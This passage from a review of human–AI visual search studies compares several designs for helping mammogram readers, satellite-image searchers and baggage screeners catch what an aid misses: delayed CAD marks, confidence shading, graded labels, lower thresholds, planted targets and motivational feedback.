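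She also suggests that in combined errors, some students trusted a wrong box over their own judgement and changed their answer to "present", which happened to be right. But if so, they should also have made more false alarms when a wrong box appeared on a mammogram without cancer, and they didn't. It seems more likely that they had found the cancer before the box appeared. However, their sensitivity on these images did not change significantly, so the explanation remains uncertain.

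The delay didn't clearly help with model misses, which is surprising because students searched every mammogram without knowing whether a box would follow. They may have searched less carefully because they expected the aid to catch what they overlooked. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of the image when CAD would follow than when there was no CAD. The delay experiment could also have missed a real benefit, because with 20 people it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.65 standard deviations or more.

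Delaying the boxes becomes less useful as the aid improves, because more cancers then have a correct box, and the delay reduced detection of those cancers by five percentage points. The overall figures imply an average gain of about 15 points on the two kinds without a correct box if they weight all three kinds equally, or about 28 points if they weight them by number of images. If these gains and losses stayed the same, the delay would increase the total number of missed cancers once the aid correctly marked more than about 75% to 85% of them.

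In the first experiment, students could choose after their first answer whether to see the aid's output, and they did so on only 34% of the mammograms. Their false alarm rate was 17%, compared with 30% when boxes appeared automatically, but they missed 32% of the cancers instead of 26%, having never seen many of the correct boxes. The share of missed cancers among those the aid had not marked did not differ significantly. When students did ask for the output, wrong boxes led to more false alarms than when boxes appeared automatically, so the choice reduced false alarms mainly because students seldom used the aid.

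Two earlier studies found more favourable results for aids that people consult on request. Kunar points out that one used images in which cancer was common and the other rewarded good performance with points, which may have encouraged people to consult the aid more often.

Some evidence suggests that when marks appear affects how well radiologists search. Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, describe a 2004 study by Zheng and colleagues in which radiologists found fewer of the unmarked targets when marks appeared with the image. Marks that appeared after a first reading made little difference. Delaying the marks seems to have removed their harm for these readers, along with most of their benefit.

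### Marks that show confidence

A classifier usually gives each part of an image a score for how likely it is to contain a target, and draws a box if the score exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a target that scores 0.49 gets no box, just like an empty patch that scores 0.01. Kneusel and Mozer tested a display that shows this difference by colouring the image a more intense red where the score is higher.

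In one experiment, 90 Mechanical Turk workers each searched 36 satellite photographs for McDonald's restaurants. Two thirds of the photographs contained one. Unlike most aids in this field, the one they used was a real classifier, a neural network trained for the task. A buzzer sounded when workers clicked on the wrong place, and they could then keep looking or give up. They found 71% of the restaurants when the aid marked the photographs with shading, 63% when it used boxes and 44% when there were no marks.

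Shading also helped with restaurants that scored below 0.5 and so had no box in the other display. People found more of these with shading than with boxes or no marks. The researchers rotated the same images through all three displays, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the result. The evidence that shading helps people find targets the model misses is stronger than the equivalent evidence for any of the warnings.

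Shading probably helps because it faintly marks targets the model is unsure about. It would do little for a target that scores close to zero, because that part of the image would look like the background. People also took longer to decide that an image contained no restaurant with shading (11.3 seconds) than with boxes (9.6 seconds).

Another 90 people, who got no feedback until they had submitted their answer, performed worse. They found 34% of the restaurants with shading, 29% with boxes and 18% with no marks. Both kinds of mark also led people to report more restaurants where there were none. Sensitivity was higher with shading than with boxes, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.057).

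An aid can also express confidence in its verdict on the whole image. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had 18 graduate students search X-ray images of bags, 30% of which contained a prohibited item. A simulated aid labelled each bag and was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of them. It used either two labels, "Danger" and "Safe", or four labels that also expressed doubt. The table shows the expected results per 100 bags for the 80% accurate aid with four labels.

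| Label | Bags with a prohibited item | Bags without one | Share with an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 17 | 5 | 77% |
| Warning | 7 | 9 | 44% |
| Possible safe | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| Safe | 2 | 40 | 5% |

With two labels, the six items this aid misses are spread over 62 bags marked "Safe". With four labels, a screener could reach four of the six by searching only the 20 bags marked "Possible safe". In principle, she can use the extra labels to decide which unmarked images to search carefully, which a warning about misses doesn't let her do.

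The students did not clearly benefit from the additional labels. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two sets of labels when the aid was 70% or 80% accurate. At 90%, sensitivity was significantly lower with four labels (d′ = 1.87). The aid alone had a d′ of 2.56, so students could have done better by copying it. Zhou thinks the additional labels caused confusion without adding much useful information. But only six students worked with each level of accuracy, so one or two confused students could have produced much of the difference. Zhou does not report sensitivity separately for the aid's misses, so it is unknown how the labels affected students' performance when the aid missed a target.

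These results don't necessarily conflict with the satellite experiments. Red shading shows where to look, but a screener who sees "Possible safe" still has to search the whole bag.

Zhou also tested an "automated decision" display that hid every bag the aid considered safe, as in alarm-only screening. With the 80% accurate aid, even a careful screener would then miss at least six of every 30 prohibited items. Students who worked with the 90% accurate aid nevertheless gave this display the highest average trust ratings, although most of the differences were not significant. Zhou did not compare how well these students detected prohibited items with this display and with the others.

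### Marking doubtful regions

Designers can also lower the aid's threshold so that it marks more regions. The aid then misses fewer targets but marks more images without a target. If Zhou's 80% accurate aid treated "Possible safe" bags as suspicious, it would miss two items per 100 bags instead of six, but raise 30 false alarms instead of 14.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 images contain a target. It assumes that people find every target the aid marks and 40% of those it misses, and that they accept 20% of its false alarms.

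| | Strict threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Targets the aid marks | 80 | 95 |
| Targets it leaves unmarked | 20 | 5 |
| False alarms it raises | 45 | 180 |
| Share of marks that are right | 64% | 35% |
| Targets people find | 88 | 97 |
| False alarms people accept | 9 | 36 |

People find nine more targets with the lower threshold, but they have to check 135 more wrong marks, and they accept 27 more of them. That is 15 extra checks and three extra false alarms for each additional target, which may be worth it if the target is a tumour or a weapon.

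A warning could achieve the same gain at the strict threshold only by raising the share of unmarked targets that people find from 40% to 85%. Even people without an aid found about 74% of the targets at Sandia. Sandia's general warning appeared to raise the share of unmarked targets found by 11 percentage points. The same increase here would lead people to find only about two more targets, though with no extra marks to check.

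The trade-off is much worse when targets are rare. If five images in 1,000 contain a target and everything else stays the same, finding each additional target takes about 330 extra checks and produces about 66 extra false alarms.

The example also assumes that people treat marks the same way even when most of them are wrong. If people became so used to dismissing marks that they overlooked about one in ten marked targets, the lower threshold would lose its advantage. They might also miss a larger share of the unmarked targets, but this matters less because only five remain.

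Studies that Kneusel and Mozer review give reason to doubt the assumption. In 2001, Zheng and colleagues varied how many targets an aid marked correctly and how many false marks it made. Radiologists did better with an aid that marked 90% of the targets and averaged half a false mark per image. They did worse with aids that marked fewer targets or made more false marks, mainly because they overlooked more unmarked targets. In a 2004 study, readers missed twice as many targets when the aid marked the wrong place as when it marked nothing.

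But false marks don't always have this effect. The marked satellite images had six boxes on average, at most one of which could be right, and people found unmarked restaurants about as often as they did without boxes. They got feedback on every image, which may have kept them looking outside the boxes.

None of these studies tested how lowering a single aid's threshold changes the total number of targets found. The invented case shows that the gain could be large when many missed targets score just below the threshold. If most missed targets score near zero, lowering the threshold will mainly add false alarms.

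### Planting known targets

One response to the low-prevalence effect is to make targets seem more common, as airports do when they project pictures of threats onto real bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes four experiments on a similar method, none of which used an aid.

In the first, 102 students looked for a T among L-shapes in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. They did this twice, once with 50 extra displays added. For about half of the students, the extra displays all contained a T and were scattered through the session, and feedback after each one showed where the T was. The others saw the extra displays in a single block, with feedback, and half of those displays contained a T. With either arrangement, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays than they did without the extra ones, and false alarms remained rare.

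Later experiments had two possible targets, a T and an O, and used only the scattered displays. In one experiment, students found 75.6% of the ordinary targets with planted displays and 68.0% without them. In another, the figures were 74.4% and 68.7%. When all the planted targets were of one kind, students got no better at finding the other kind.

Eye tracking suggested that this was because planting targets changed where students searched more than how long they searched. The share of targets that students never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, but they didn't inspect significantly more letters before deciding that a target was absent. They looked first at the letters that resembled the more frequently planted target.

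This may limit how much the method helps people find targets that the aid misses. If the planted targets had boxes around them, people might learn to expect targets in boxes. A better version would plant targets in images that the aid had left unmarked, so that an unmarked target seemed less unusual. The planted targets would still need to resemble the ones the aid tends to miss.

This approach could also require many planted images. In the first experiment, 50 planted displays raised the share of displays that contained a target from 10% to 25%. At the strict threshold in the invented case, 20 of 875 unmarked images contain a target, and raising that share to 25% would take another 265 images with targets. A lower share might be enough, but experiments without an aid cannot show whether it is.

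More direct attempts to make people search thoroughly have been disappointing. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which an eye tracker showed people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at. The feedback did not make their searches more thorough or reduce the effect of rare targets. Making people wait before they could answer did not eliminate the effect.

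### Motivation and false feedback

People may also overlook targets because they have little reason to keep searching. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota tested several ways to change this in October 2025. Each of their five experiments had 20 students per group, targets in 4% of the images, and no aid.

In the first, some students read invented feedback after each block of mammograms, saying that they were missing about 40% of the cancers while most people missed 20%. These students missed far fewer cancers than students who got no feedback (d = 1.63), but also made more false alarms (d = 1.29). They had become more willing to answer "present", but their sensitivity didn't change significantly. Telling students that they were doing better than average made no significant difference.

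In the second experiment, the researchers told students that both their misses and their false alarms were worse than average. This group made more false alarms than the group without feedback and did not miss significantly fewer cancers.

Honest encouragement had mixed results. Signing a pledge to search as well as they could helped students find more Ts among L-shapes, but made no significant difference with mammograms. In the last experiment, students who read that accurate mammogram reading may help save lives missed fewer cancers than those who read a neutral text (d = 0.87, Bayes factor 5.2), without significantly more false alarms. They also took longer before deciding that a mammogram was clear.

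That text is as easy to add as a warning, and a greater willingness to say "present" could help people find targets that the model misses. The Sandia participants seemed to demand much more evidence for a target when the aid had marked nothing, and motivation might offset this. But it might also make people accept more of the aid's false alarms, or check its marks more carefully without searching the unmarked images. Kunar and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an aid could itself reduce motivation because people may leave the work to it.

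Another problem with using false feedback outside the laboratory is that it depends on deceiving people who may learn their real results. Accurate feedback on planted targets would avoid this.

### Comparing a change with a warning

None of these studies compared a warning with a change to the aid's marks or to the order of work. Skitka's flight simulation tested training about errors alongside a display that added the word "Verify", but "Verify" is itself a short warning, and the task was not an image search.

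Kunar's second experiment and Kunar and Watson's third can be roughly compared because both used the same proportions of cancers and boxes. When a box was wrong, the strong warning reduced false alarms but did not significantly reduce misses, while delaying the boxes reduced misses but did not significantly change false alarms. Neither clearly helped with cancers that had no box. A warning and a delay might work well together, but the experiments involved different students, and the comparison group in the warning experiment had read that they should use the boxes.

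A direct test would randomly assign people to the ordinary display or the changed display, each with or without a warning. All four groups would search the same images with the same aid, and a fifth group would search them without it as a baseline. If people's rates of catching the model's misses varied as much as they did at Sandia, the test would need about 200 people per group to reliably find a ten-point difference.

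The researchers would need to ask people to click on the target, so that accidental correct answers didn't count. They would also need to record false alarms, time per image and how often people found correctly marked targets, because a delayed box or a lower threshold can make these worse. The task should be long enough to compare early images with late ones, since people may forget a warning they read at the start, while a changed display stays visible throughout.
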